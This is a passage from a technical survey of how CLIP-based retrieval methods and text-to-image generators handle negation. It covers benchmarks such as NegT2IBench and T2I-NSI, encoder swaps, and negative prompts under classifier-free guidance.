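This covers only the part of the contrastive loss that rewards true pairs. The loss also pushes captions away from the other photos in the batch, and a photo of a cat with a dog would push the weight below zero. The paper replies that "without" appears in every such caption while any particular object is rarely denied, so the encoder would learn a general response to "without" that ignores the object. CoN-CLIP fits that prediction, since it gives nearly the same embedding to many different denials. CLIP-CC12M is harder to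 judge, because it gets a third of NegBench's negated answers right on COCO, but so does CoN-CLIP. That score therefore can't show that CLIP-CC12M has learned to reject particular objects.

The method first removes the denied object's direction from the caption's embedding, much as *Seeing What’s Not There* does. It then subtracts a penalty based on the photo:

$$s = \tilde t \cdot v - w\,\sigma\big(50\,(v \cdot e_n - \tau)\big)$$

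Here $\tilde t$ is the corrected caption embedding, $v$ the photo's embedding and $e_n$ the embedding of the denied object. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The baseline $\tau$ is the photo's own similarity to what the caption affirms, so the penalty is large only when the photo matches "toaster" about as well as it matches "kitchen". (The full formula has another term, but it is a constant when the caption affirms only one thing.)

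In the example, the sigmoid gives 0.12 for the kitchen with a toaster and 0.004 for the one without. Their effect on the ranking depends on the weight $w$, which is one divided by the square root of the number of candidates, so the penalty shrinks as the collection grows. Suppose $\tilde t$ scores the photos as "a kitchen" did, at 0.30 and 0.29. In a collection of 50 photos, $w$ is 0.14 and the scores become 0.283 and 0.289, so the kitchen without a toaster ranks first. In a collection of 5,000, $w$ is 0.014, the penalty is at most 0.014, and the kitchen with the toaster stays first.

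The paper's results are consistent with this. With SigLIP 2, adding the penalty to the corrected caption raised negated retrieval among 5,000 photos by 1.3 points. On COCO-Confusion, where each gallery has at most 100 photos and many show the negated object, the gain was 8.5 points. The paper's own explanation for the difference, however, is that large collections contain few misleading photos.

COCO-Confusion measures mean average precision, which is 100 when every suitable photo ranks above every unsuitable one. For queries with one affirmed and one denied object, a CLIP model from LAION-2B scored 63.2. Removing the denied direction alone raised this to 73.2, and the full method reached 82.8. Between half and four fifths of the photos in a gallery are suitable, so a random order would score between about 50 and 80, and plain CLIP may be no better than that. Two retrained models, NegationCLIP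 and CLIP-CC12M, scored 72.9 and 68.8, though both started from OpenAI's weights rather than the LAION-2B model's.

Diluting and rejecting are harder to tell apart than these results suggest. According to the paper's appendix, its version of the earlier correction subtracts 1.9 times the caption's component along the denied object. Subtracting the component once would bring the denied object's weight to zero, so subtracting 1.9 times as much makes it negative. The correction also adds back a neutral text embedding, which may cancel some of that negative weight.

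### CLIPGlasses: predicting how strongly to repel

The methods so far find the denied object in the words of the caption, while CLIPGlasses, the method of *Not Just What's There*, uses the text encoder's states. Its Lens module, described earlier, turns those states into an embedding of the denied object. A second module, Frame, predicts a repulsion strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the caption and the photo. The final score is the ordinary similarity between caption and photo minus $\lambda$ times the photo's similarity to the denied object's embedding.

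With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the kitchen with a toaster would score 0.31 − 0.13 = 0.18 and the other kitchen 0.28 − 0.09 = 0.19. To test whether $\lambda$ follows the wording, the researchers had a language model rephrase 500 captions at four levels of firmness. The predicted $\lambda$ fell steadily from "no" through "not any" and "appears to be absent" to "may not be".

CLIPGlasses scored 96.6 per cent on CC-Neg after training on that dataset, but a large enough fixed penalty for negators would do just as well there. With the same training it scored 34.5 per cent on NegBench's COCO questions, and 35.9 per cent when trained on NegBench's retrieval captions instead. The paper gives no score for plain CLIP on these questions. It reports 10.2 per cent for NegCLIP, while other papers report 26.8, so the 39 per cent that others report for plain CLIP is probably not comparable either. It is therefore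 unknown how much CLIPGlasses improves CLIP on this test.

### NAES: a small text splitter and a reflected score

NAES uses NegSplit, a splitter with about 2 million parameters, trained on 181,734 synthetic captions and no images. NegSplit marks the negated phrase and classifies the caption as affirmative, hybrid or purely negated. NAES leaves affirmative captions unchanged. For a hybrid caption, it deletes the negated phrase, scores the rest, and applies the correction from the kitchen example.

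A purely negated caption such as "no toaster" leaves nothing to match after the deletion. NAES instead measures the evidence $e$ for a toaster in the photo and reflects it around a reference $c$:

$$s = 2c - e$$

With $c$ at 0.267, evidence of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.234, and evidence of 0.22 becomes 0.314. To avoid missing small objects, NAES compares "toaster" with the whole photo and with 13 smaller crops, and keeps the strongest match. Pokhrel and colleagues set the reference using web photos in which an object detector had marked objects present or absent. This part of the method covers only the 80 object names in COCO, which NegBench's COCO questions also use.

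The table compares the methods' scores, in per cent, with ViT-B/32 encoders. Retrieval is the share of negated COCO captions whose photo ranks in the top five.

| Encoder and method | COCO questions | VOC2007 questions | Negated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's CLIP** | 39.3 | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| SpaceVLM | 66.3 | 81.1 | 55.1 |
| PeakPatch | 74.3 | 65.5 | 56.9 |
| NAES, each option scored alone | 70.3 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
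| NAES, options compared | 78.7 | 91.5 | – |
| **CLIP from LAION-2B** | 24.8 | 27.6 | 57.3 |
| Know-Thy-Not | 79.5 | 92.1 | 62.0 |
| NAES, each option scored alone | 74.6 | 81.4 | 64.7 |
| NAES, options compared | 82.4 | 93.0 | – |

Pokhrel and colleagues measured the NAES and plain CLIP figures themselves, and the rest come from the other methods' papers. CLIP-CC12M, the best-known retrained model, scores about 54 per cent on the COCO questions.

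For retrieval, most of NAES's gain comes from dilution. With OpenAI's CLIP, the right photo came first for 25.0 per cent of negated captions. Averaging the rankings from two wordings of the query raised this to 26.9, deleting the denied phrase raised it to 31.7, and lowering the scores of photos that match the denied object raised it to 33.3. That last step contributes about 1.5 of the 8.3 points gained. Sammani and colleagues' objection that NegBench counts some suitable photos as wrong applies to these figures too.

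### Help from the other answer options

The highest NAES scores depend on comparing the four answer options with one another. NAES lists every object the options mention, averages the photo's evidence for them, and uses that average as the reference.

In the earlier question about a dog on a sofa, the photo's similarity was 0.27 to "dog" and 0.19 to "cat", for an average of 0.23. An affirmed object adds its similarity minus the average to a caption's score, and a denied object adds the average minus its similarity. "Does not include a cat" therefore gets +0.04, and the other three options get −0.04. NAES uses these values only for purely negated options, after rescaling them to match the scores of the other options.

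This works well on the test, but a search engine has only one query and no other captions to compare it with. When NAES scores each option alone, its accuracy with the LAION-2B model falls from 82.4 to 74.6 per cent. That is still three times plain CLIP's score, but lower than the 79.5 per cent that Know-Thy-Not reaches using the number of options but not their content.

The comparison is also less reliable with other sets of options. When Pokhrel and colleagues added false options from other questions, NAES's accuracy dropped from 82.4 per cent with four options to 68.2 with eight, and plain CLIP's fell from 24.8 to 18.5. In a harsher test with OpenAI's CLIP, they replaced one wrong option with a hybrid caption that denies something visible, such as "includes a dog but not a sofa" for the photo of a dog on a sofa. NAES's accuracy fell from 78.7 to 60.0 per cent, and to 60.2 when it scored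 each option alone. Without its negated part, the caption reads "includes a dog", which matches the photo well, and the penalty for the sofa is too small to outweigh that match.

Some of the accuracy on negated answers doesn't depend on the photo. With OpenAI's CLIP, NAES got 84.5 per cent of these COCO questions right. When the evidence for each object came from an unrelated photo, NAES still got 48.6 per cent. With no photo it got 50.0 per cent, because it nearly always chose one of the purely negated options. The fair baseline is therefore about 50 per cent, not the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so the photo adds about 35 points.

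### Denied attributes, events and relations

Most of the tests above negate the presence of an object. NegRefCOCOg instead has phrases such as a skier "not looking at the camera", where finding a skier in the photo isn't enough to tell whether the phrase applies. For these phrases, NAES rewrites the negation as a positive statement and subtracts that statement's score. For example, the score for "silver refrigerator that is not open" is the photo's similarity to "silver refrigerator" minus its similarity to "silver refrigerator that is open".

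This helped little. Plain CLIP chose the right picture for 58.0 per cent of the 440 phrases. NAES reached 60.7 per cent with one version of the splitter and 64.1 per cent with another, but neither gain is large enough to rule out chance. Hand-written rules made for this dataset reached 67.3 per cent.

| What the phrase denies | Phrases | Plain CLIP, correct | NAES (60.7% version), correct |
|---|---|---|---|
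| Existence of an object | 246 | 150 | 154 |
| Attribute or state | 58 | 33 | 26 |
| Event | 83 | 43 | 51 |
| Relation | 22 | 10 | 14 |

The remaining 31 phrases fit none of these classes. NAES does worse than plain CLIP on attributes, and its gains are eight phrases on events and four on relations. CLIP is also weak at the positive versions of such statements, scoring near chance on who is doing what to whom, so subtracting the score for one of them may add mostly noise. *Not Just What's There* mentions a harder kind of negation, such as "not authentic", for which the picture may contain nothing to detect.

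### What CLIP contributes and what comes from outside

For "a kitchen with no toaster", SpaceVLM and NAES give the text encoder "a kitchen" and "a photo of a toaster", and a formula outside the encoder turns the toaster's score into a penalty. The encoder never processes the "no", so their high scores aren't evidence that it represents negation. Know-Thy-Not gives the encoder the whole caption, but it deletes the negated object's direction from the encoder's output and applies the penalty separately.

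The scores do depend on how well the encoder recognises objects. In Pokhrel and colleagues' comparison, SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 is the best encoder at ordinary retrieval but one of the worst on the COCO questions, at 25.1 per cent. With NAES it gets the highest score, 84.8 per cent.

Another model can replace CLIP even for that part. On VALSE's questions about whether an object exists, NAES raised accuracy from 69.3 to 77.6 per cent using CLIP's similarities, and to 82.2 per cent using the object detector OWL-ViT instead.

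The language processing can also be very simple. On 60 COCO queries, retrieval worked equally well whether the negated phrases were identified by hand, by NegSplit, or by a parser with a fixed list of negators. But these captions have regular wording, so the result may not hold for complicated sentences that rule-based splitters can't handle.

Unlike the other methods, CLIPGlasses and PeakPatch use states from inside the encoder, so their results are evidence about what it represents. So far, using those states has shown no consistent advantage over splitting the text. With OpenAI's CLIP, PeakPatch scores 4 points higher than NAES on the COCO questions when NAES scores each option alone, but more than 15 points lower on VOC2007.

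## Image generators that draw what the prompt rules out

An image generator has to act on a negation while it draws, whereas a search engine can correct for one after CLIP has scored existing photos. The prompt "a desk without a lamp" often produces a desk with a lamp on it. Many generators use CLIP's text encoder, so the encoder is a likely cause when a negated prompt (a prompt that contains a negator) goes wrong. But the part of the generator that draws could also fail to act on a negation that the encoder represents well.

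### How the words of a prompt reach the picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. During training, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed picture. An image network $\epsilon_\theta$ then has to predict that noise from the noisy picture $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

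$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\rVert^2\big]$$

Stable Diffusion encodes captions with the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14. This encoder has 123 million parameters, while the network that generates the image has about 860 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

The caption enters the image network through cross-attention, which lets every patch of the picture draw on every token of the text. If $h_j$ is CLIP's final state at token $j$, patch $i$ receives

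$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,W_V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot W_K h_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot W_K h_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where the network computes $q_i$ from the patch, $d$ is the length of $q_i$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The keys $W_K h_j$ settle where in the picture a word's content appears, and the values $W_V h_j$ supply what it looks like, as *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) explains. Each noun therefore has its own map over the picture. For "a lion with a crown", *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) extracts one map for "lion" and another for "crown".

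Suppose that for "a desk without a lamp", a patch just above the desktop gives 40 per cent of its attention to "desk", 30 to "lamp", 10 to "without" and 20 to the other tokens. The patch receives a mixture in which the lamp's features have a weight of 0.3. The weights are always positive, so "without" can't subtract the lamp's features. Giving "without" a larger share of the attention would shrink the shares of "desk", "lamp" and all the other tokens by the same factor.

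To affect the lamp in particular, a negation has to be encoded in the state at "lamp" or at a later token. CLIP's causal mask lets the state at "lamp" include a negation that comes before the word, but not one that comes after it, as in "the lamp is not on the desk".

For negation to work, the image network must also have learned to leave out what the text encoder's states mark as negated. The training loss could teach this if, for example, a photo of a bare desk had the caption "a desk without a lamp", because a network that predicted the noise as if a lamp were present would be wrong. But Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's web captions, and Kamath and colleagues estimated that only about 0.1 per cent of those contain a negation that is true of the picture. The image network's training therefore did as little to teach it "without" as CLIP's did.

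Newer generators rely less on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with Google's language model T5. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026; not the team that made NegationCLIP) describes such combinations as a way to capture both the overall meaning and the details of a prompt. Other generators drop CLIP's text encoder. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, and FLUX.2-dev uses a model from the French company Mistral. Language models learn from ordinary text, so they should represent negation better than CLIP. Like CLIP, however, they pass the generator a separate state for the word "lamp".

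### NegT2IBench: a red cup and a non-red cup

An image can satisfy a negated prompt by accident. Cups rarely fly, so almost any image of a cup fits "a cup that is not flying", and a generator can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) guards against both problems. A language model chose negations of things that could plausibly appear, and an image passes only if it shows every object the prompt names.

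The benchmark has 4,800 prompts in six categories: colour, material, direction, proximity, relative size and depth. Each prompt contains up to two statements that must be true of the picture and up to two that must be false. "A red cup" contains one asserted statement, and "a non-red cup" contains one denied statement about the same object. Comparing such prompts separates the effect of negation from the difficulty of long prompts. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt with each of eleven model configurations, or 211,200 in total.

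The scoring uses programs that detect objects, outline them and estimate depth. For colours, SigLIP 2 compares the cut-out object with a list of colour names, so it never has to process a negator. The researchers compared the programs' scores with labels from three people on 600 pictures. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, was 72.0 between the programs and the majority label, and 65.6 between single annotators and the other two. The researchers had set some of the programs' thresholds on 140 of the same pictures, which may have raised the 72.0 slightly.

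They also tried model judges, and the best of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, did a little better at 74.3. But asking "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?" lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 7.8 points and a smaller judge's by 18.8. A judge that mishandles negation is unreliable for scoring a test of negation, so it matters how the other benchmarks phrase their questions.

Nine of the eleven configurations scored lower on one denied statement than on one asserted statement, by 22.7 points on average. The table shows eight of the eleven, with accuracy in per cent:

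| Generator | Text input comes from | One asserted statement | One denied statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1 | 44.1 |
| HiDream-I1 | CLIP, T5 and a language model | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | A language model that also produces the picture | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | A language model | 63.7 | 31.4 |
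| Qwen-Image | A language model | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | A language model | 72.8 | 29.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | A language model | 76.3 | 42.6 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better on denials because it often fails to draw what a prompt asks for. A generator that can't reliably put a backpack above a parking meter will often satisfy "the backpack is not above the parking meter" by accident, while one that accurately draws the scene a prompt describes but ignores "not" will do badly. The size of the drop therefore doesn't rank the models by how well they handle negation. FLUX.2-klein-9B falls by 43.8 points partly because it starts from a higher score.

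Accuracy drops most for colour, from an average of 85.0 per cent across the models on prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3 per cent on prompts like "a non-red cup". Under the scoring rule, any given picture passes exactly one of the two prompts, so a generator that treated "non-red" exactly like "red" would pass at most 15 per cent of the negated prompts. The models do somewhat better, so "non" has some effect. But a generator given only "a cup" would probably do much better still, since most cups are not red. Elfatairy and colleagues did not include such a control prompt, which they name as a limitation.

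Proximity scores barely change under negation, at 45.8 per cent for asserted statements and 43.2 for denied ones. This small gap is not good evidence that the models handle negation best in this category, because "near" and "far from" are exact complements in the scoring. A generator that ignored both the relation and the "not" would pass about half of each kind, minus the pictures that fail because an object is missing, and the models score close to that. Denied depth statements score slightly higher than asserted ones, 44.0 against 41.7, because over half of the denied ones that pass do so only because the program could not tell which object was in front.

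The benchmark also records why each statement failed. Of 280,067 failures, 41.5 per cent were denials where the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden, and 25.9 per cent were assertions that the picture contradicted. Most of the rest came from missing or surplus objects. Across all the pictures, the eight kinds of prompt contain 237,600 assertions and the same number of denials, so the generators drew the forbidden colour, material or arrangement for about 49 per cent of the denials.

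Every model does worse when a prompt combines statements. With two assertions and two denials in one prompt, the best model got 8.4 per cent of the pictures right. The drop is partly due to the ordinary difficulty of long prompts, because accuracy on two assertions is already far below accuracy on one.

NegT2IBench does not test prompts that rule out a whole object, such as a desk with no lamp. It also uses only one English pattern for negated attributes ("non-red") and one for negated relations ("is not above"). Few people would type "a non-red cup", and a generator might treat "a cup that isn't red" differently.

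### T2I-NSI: the same scene with and without the denial

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) presents T2I-NSI, a larger benchmark of 759,869 pairs of prompts. Each pair describes the same scene with and without negation. The negation has five kinds of target: objects, attributes, relations, combinations and nested cases. It can be a separate word ("no streetlights"), a prefix or suffix ("unlit") or an opposite ("dirty" for "clean").

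For each pair, the generator makes one picture per prompt, starting from the same noise where the service allows it. Three programs rate how clearly each picture shows the target: CLIP, InstructBLIP (a model that answers questions about pictures) and the object detector GroundingDINO. They receive only the positive description, "lit lamp" for the prompt "unlit lamp". The median of their ratings is $R^+$ for the plain prompt and $R^-$ for the negated one, and the score is the difference:

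$$\text{NSI} = R^+ - R^-$$

A generator that always drew the target when asked, and always left it out when told to, would score close to 1. One that made the same picture both times would score 0. Gautam and colleagues made about 304,000 pictures with each of three open models and far fewer with three closed ones:

| Generator | Prompt pairs | NSI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 151,970 | 0.020 |
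| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 151,970 | 0.038 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |

Different language models wrote the prompts for the open and closed models, so the researchers also ran the open models on the closed models' prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times the open models' average, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image about 3.3 times. Midjourney scored no better than the open models.

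The generators mostly drew the target both when the prompt asked for it and when the prompt ruled it out. They almost never drew it only when the prompt ruled it out. For "There is not an ambulance on the road", all three open models drew an ambulance. When the prompt described a tiger as "absent from the dense jungle clearing", FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image left the tiger out and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 on opposites such as "dirty", compared with 0.027 on denials with a separate negating word. An opposite names something the generator can draw, so the generator doesn't have to process a negator.

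#### What the score misses

These scores are so low that one might expect the generators to leave out nothing at all. Part of the reason is the way the benchmark combines the ratings. CLIP's ratings hardly vary, with most of them between 0.58 and 0.63, and the average gap between plain and negated pictures was at most 0.004 for CLIP and 0.011 for the detector. InstructBLIP's gap was 0.09 to 0.16. The invented ratings below show what the median can do when the generator obeys the prompt and draws no lamp:

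| Program | "a desk with a lamp" | "a desk without a lamp", no lamp drawn |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| GroundingDINO | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The lamp is gone, and the score is 0.06. CLIP and the detector would also have small averages if the generators really drew the lamp almost every time, so the averages alone can't show how often this happens.

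Nine annotators looked at pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 without seeing the prompts and judged whether each showed the target. In the representative sample of 600 pairs, they found the denied target in 87.3 per cent of the pictures made from negated prompts. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the failure is real and common. The automatic score gave a similar figure, 85.3 per cent, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the researchers chose the score's cutoff of 0.5 after seeing the results.

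The people and the programs often disagreed on finer distinctions. The researchers sorted each pair into categories, such as "drawn both times" or "drawn when asked and left out when denied". The two sets of labels matched for 42 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People judged that the generator had fully obeyed in 6.2 per cent of the pairs, while the programs judged that it had in 0.5 per cent. The human and automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.27 on the representative pairs, where nearly all the pictures still showed the target and the scores therefore varied little. The correlation rose to 0.69 on 120 extra pairs that the researchers had picked for their rarer outcomes.

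The annotators also disagreed, mainly because one group of three applied the scale inconsistently. Leaving that group out raised the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.31, so that inconsistency doesn't explain the mismatch.

The human check supports the main finding for two open models, but no person rated the closed models' pictures, so the ranking of the generators depends on the automatic score. GPT-Image-1.5 probably does better than the open models, since the gap is large compared with the sampling error and the same programs rated all the pictures. But the factor of 3.5 does not measure how much more often it follows the prompt.

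### Putting a retrained encoder into a generator

The most direct way to find CLIP's share of the fault is to replace its text encoder and leave the image network alone. This is possible with encoders such as NegationCLIP and TNG-CLIP because their makers retrained only the text half. The results of five such swaps, in per cent:

| Test | Generator | Judge | Original CLIP | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
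| Park and colleagues, 107 prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | mPLUG | 29.5 | 44.9 (NegationCLIP) |
| Park and colleagues, 107 prompts | SDXL | mPLUG | 30.8 | 42.1 (NegationCLIP) |
| *SpaceVLM*, same 107 prompts | GALIP | Gemma 3 | 27.3 | 44.5 (NegationCLIP) |
| *TNG-CLIP*, 2,000 prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GPT-4o | 32.6 | 45.7 (TNG-CLIP) |
| Elfatairy and colleagues, 4,800 prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Detection programs | 14.5 | 14.9 (NegationCLIP) |

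In the first four tests, a picture passes if it shows what the prompt asks for and omits what it rules out. Park and colleagues used ChatGPT to write prompts such as "a dog not running" and "a street with no lights", and made five pictures for each. Replacing the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about 82 more correct pictures out of 535. The score for general agreement between prompt and picture stayed the same for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but fell from 0.849 to 0.802 for SDXL, which has two text encoders. Park and colleagues replaced both, and suspect that this disrupted the match between the text encoders and the image network.

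Their judge, mPLUG, is weak. In Elfatairy and colleagues' comparison with human labels, it reached a kappa of only 16 and judged 59 per cent of the denied statements correctly. Those statements concerned colours, materials and positions, so mPLUG may do better at judging whether a street has lights. Random errors by a judge would also tend to shrink a real difference between two encoders, so mPLUG's errors probably don't explain the gain. There was a similar gain with another generator when the judge was Gemma 3, a larger multimodal model from Google.

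*TNG-CLIP* introduced a larger test of the same type, Neg-TtoI. GPT-4o rewrote COCO captions so that something each one mentioned is absent, which means the denied objects belong in the scene. GPT-4o also wrote one question about what should be in the picture and one about what shouldn't, and it judged the results. SDXL scored 27.5 per cent, lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

In Neg-TtoI, the generator avoided the denied object more often with TNG-CLIP than with its original encoder, but it drew the requested part of the prompt less often. With some encoders, the loss outweighs the gain. CoN-CLIP, which gives many different negated captions nearly the same vector, lowered the score in every generator that researchers tried it in. With CoN-CLIP, GALIP's pictures avoided the denied object 68.3 per cent of the time but showed the requested subject only 27.7 per cent of the time.

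#### Why NegT2IBench found no gain

Elfatairy and colleagues found almost no change in their test, which conflicts with the other results, and they treat the comparison as only suggestive. They used a guidance scale of 9.0 with the original encoder and 7.5 with NegationCLIP. This setting controls how much the generator exaggerates the prompt's effect at each step, so the mismatch could have helped one run and hurt the other. To hide a real gain, though, the mismatch would have to cancel it almost exactly in all six categories, since none moved by more than 1.1 points.

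Even on prompts with a single denied statement, NegationCLIP barely improved on the original, scoring 44.3 per cent against 44.1. So low scores on long prompts, which leave little room for improvement, can't be the explanation either.

The type of negation is a more likely explanation. Nearly two thirds of NegationCLIP's training captions describe a missing object, and NegT2IBench has no prompts of that kind. The encoder may have learned to weaken a noun that follows "no", which would help with "a street with no lights" but not with "a non-red cup" or "the horse is not behind the mouse". NegationCLIP's retrieval gains were also larger on missing objects than on mixed negations, which fits this explanation. Running Park and colleagues' 107 prompts with NegT2IBench's generator settings, and the same guidance for both encoders, would test this.

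### A generator that takes a single vector

Unlike Stable Diffusion, GALIP takes one embedding for the whole prompt, so no separate state for "lamp" reaches the image network. If those separate states were the main cause of the problem, GALIP should handle negation better, but with the original CLIP it passes 27.3 per cent of the 107 prompts, about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison is loose because the generators and judges differ, but it suggests that a single vector has much the same affirmation bias.

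The single vector also makes it possible to use SpaceVLM's method, which embeds the affirmed and denied parts of the prompt separately and combines them by a formula. Given the combined vector, the unchanged GALIP network passed 59.7 per cent of the prompts. It drew the denied thing in 39.1 per cent of the pictures, down from 71.5 per cent, and drew the requested subject as often as before.

Five of the six encoders, including CLIP, gave almost the same result when they supplied the two parts, ending between 58.6 and 62.3 per cent. The sixth, CoN-CLIP, rose from 11.0 to 48.2. About 40 per cent of the prompts still failed, and those failures must come from the formula, the way the prompt was split, or GALIP. The test also didn't include a run with the denied phrase deleted. "A street" may already produce fewer lights than "a street with no lights", so part of the gain may come only from removing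 a word that made the generator draw lights.

SpaceVLM does not try its method on Stable Diffusion because the method produces one vector and the image network takes 77. Negating a prompt token by token would require deciding how to change the vector at "lamp" and the vectors at the end marker and padding, which carry content from the whole prompt.

### How much of the blame falls on CLIP

In generators that use only CLIP, a better text vector helps leave out objects that the prompt excludes. The retrained encoders raised the pass rate by about 11 to 17 points, and SpaceVLM's vector raised it by 32. The image network must therefore be able to leave things out at least some of the time, so CLIP's encoder is partly responsible for the failures in these systems. But with each retrained encoder, more than half of the prompts still failed.

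The generators without CLIP's text encoder also fail on negation. Qwen-Image scores 67.5 per cent on asserted statements but 35.2 on denied ones, and Z-Image-Turbo scores 63.7 and 31.4. Their encoders are language models, which are better at negation than CLIP, though far from perfect. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that an encoder's distinction between "red" and "not red" helps only if the generator can use it. They expect generators to need training on captions with true denials.

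That seems right, but the comparison across models is weak evidence about which component causes the errors, because the generators also differ in size, training data, resolution and number of steps. A language model might represent "non-red" well in its final layer while the states it passes to the image network still resemble those for "red". None of these studies examined the newer encoders' internal states.

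*Negation without Confusion* gives more evidence on what image networks can do, using a method that changes only the text embedding. It tests 480 prompts that rule out an object and scores the pictures with TIFA, which has a model answer questions about each picture and counts the answers that fit the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.460, Stable Diffusion 3 0.512, and FLUX.1 0.661. Adding T5, as the last two do, may help, although FLUX.1 is also a much stronger generator in general.

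The paper's main example is "a bakery with no bread", for which the generator draws bread. The generator leaves out the negated object when it is only loosely connected with the scene, such as bread in an ordinary room. The researchers conclude that the word "bakery" itself introduces bread. If they are right, handling "no" perfectly would not be enough, because the rest of the prompt would still lead the generator to draw bread.

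Their method, DeRO, has a language model write two sets of extra prompts. For "a shoe without laces", one set describes shoes with laces and the other describes shoes that have none, such as loafers and slip-ons. From each set it extracts one main direction, $\mathcal{B}$ for the unwanted version and $\mathcal{S}$ for the wanted one. With $P_\mathcal{B}$ and $P_\mathcal{S}$ as the projections onto those directions, it replaces the prompt's embedding $x$ with

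$$\hat{x} = (I - P_\mathcal{B})P_\mathcal{S}\,x + P_\mathcal{S}(I - P_\mathcal{B})\,x$$

This raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.460 to 0.595 and FLUX.1 from 0.661 to 0.842, with the image networks unchanged. But little of the original prompt remains, because both terms lie in the plane of the two extracted directions and $x$ only sets the proportions. The wanted direction comes from descriptions such as "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper", which name a kind of shoe that has no laces. Some also contain a negator, such as "a minimalist loafer with no fastening elements". The gain is therefore evidence that these image networks can draw a laceless shoe when the text names a laceless kind, but not that their encoders, or CLIP, had represented "without laces".

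It is unclear why two closed models score higher on T2I-NSI, because outsiders don't know what processes their prompts. The advantage could come from a better encoder, from training captions that contain denials, or from a language model that rewrites "a desk without a lamp" as "a bare desk" before the image is generated. All three closed models in that test date from 2025, and Elfatairy and colleagues tested only open models, so the scores may understate what the strongest generators of late 2026 can do.

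## Negative prompts: excluding a concept without a negation word

Many image generators have a second text field, the negative prompt, for things the picture should not contain. Someone who wants a desk with no lamp can type "a desk" into the main field and "a lamp" into the negative prompt. As it draws, the generator makes a prediction from each prompt and subtracts the lamp prediction from the desk prediction, which steers the image away from lamps. CLIP's text encoder represents "a lamp" well, and with this method it doesn't have to represent "without".

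### From the empty prompt to the negative prompt

The subtraction comes from classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, a program deletes the caption from a random share of the examples, so one network learns to predict the noise in a picture both with a caption and without one. During sampling, the generator makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

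$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y)) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(\varnothing))$$

As before, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ and $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt. A larger $w$ gives pictures that match the prompt better but vary less. Many programs show the user $1+w$ instead and call it the guidance scale.

A negative prompt $y^-$ simply takes the place of the empty one:

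$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y)) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y^-))$$

To follow one step, suppose that each prediction affects the picture in only two ways, by pushing it towards a desk and towards a lamp. Let the invented strengths be (1.0, 0.4) for "a desk", since desks often have lamps, and (1.0, 0.8) for "a desk without a lamp". "A lamp" gets (0.3, 0.9) and the empty prompt (0.2, 0.1). With $w$ = 2, the generator triples the main prediction and subtracts the other one twice:

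| Main prompt | Subtracted prompt | Push towards a desk | Push towards a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a desk" | empty | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| "a desk without a lamp" | empty | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| "a desk" | "a lamp" | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| "a desk without a lamp" | "a lamp" | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Only the prompts in the third row push the picture away from lamps. In the second row, guidance amplifies the encoder's affirmation bias along with everything else in the prompt. The fourth row shows that users should also delete the negated phrase from the main prompt, because otherwise the two fields work against each other.

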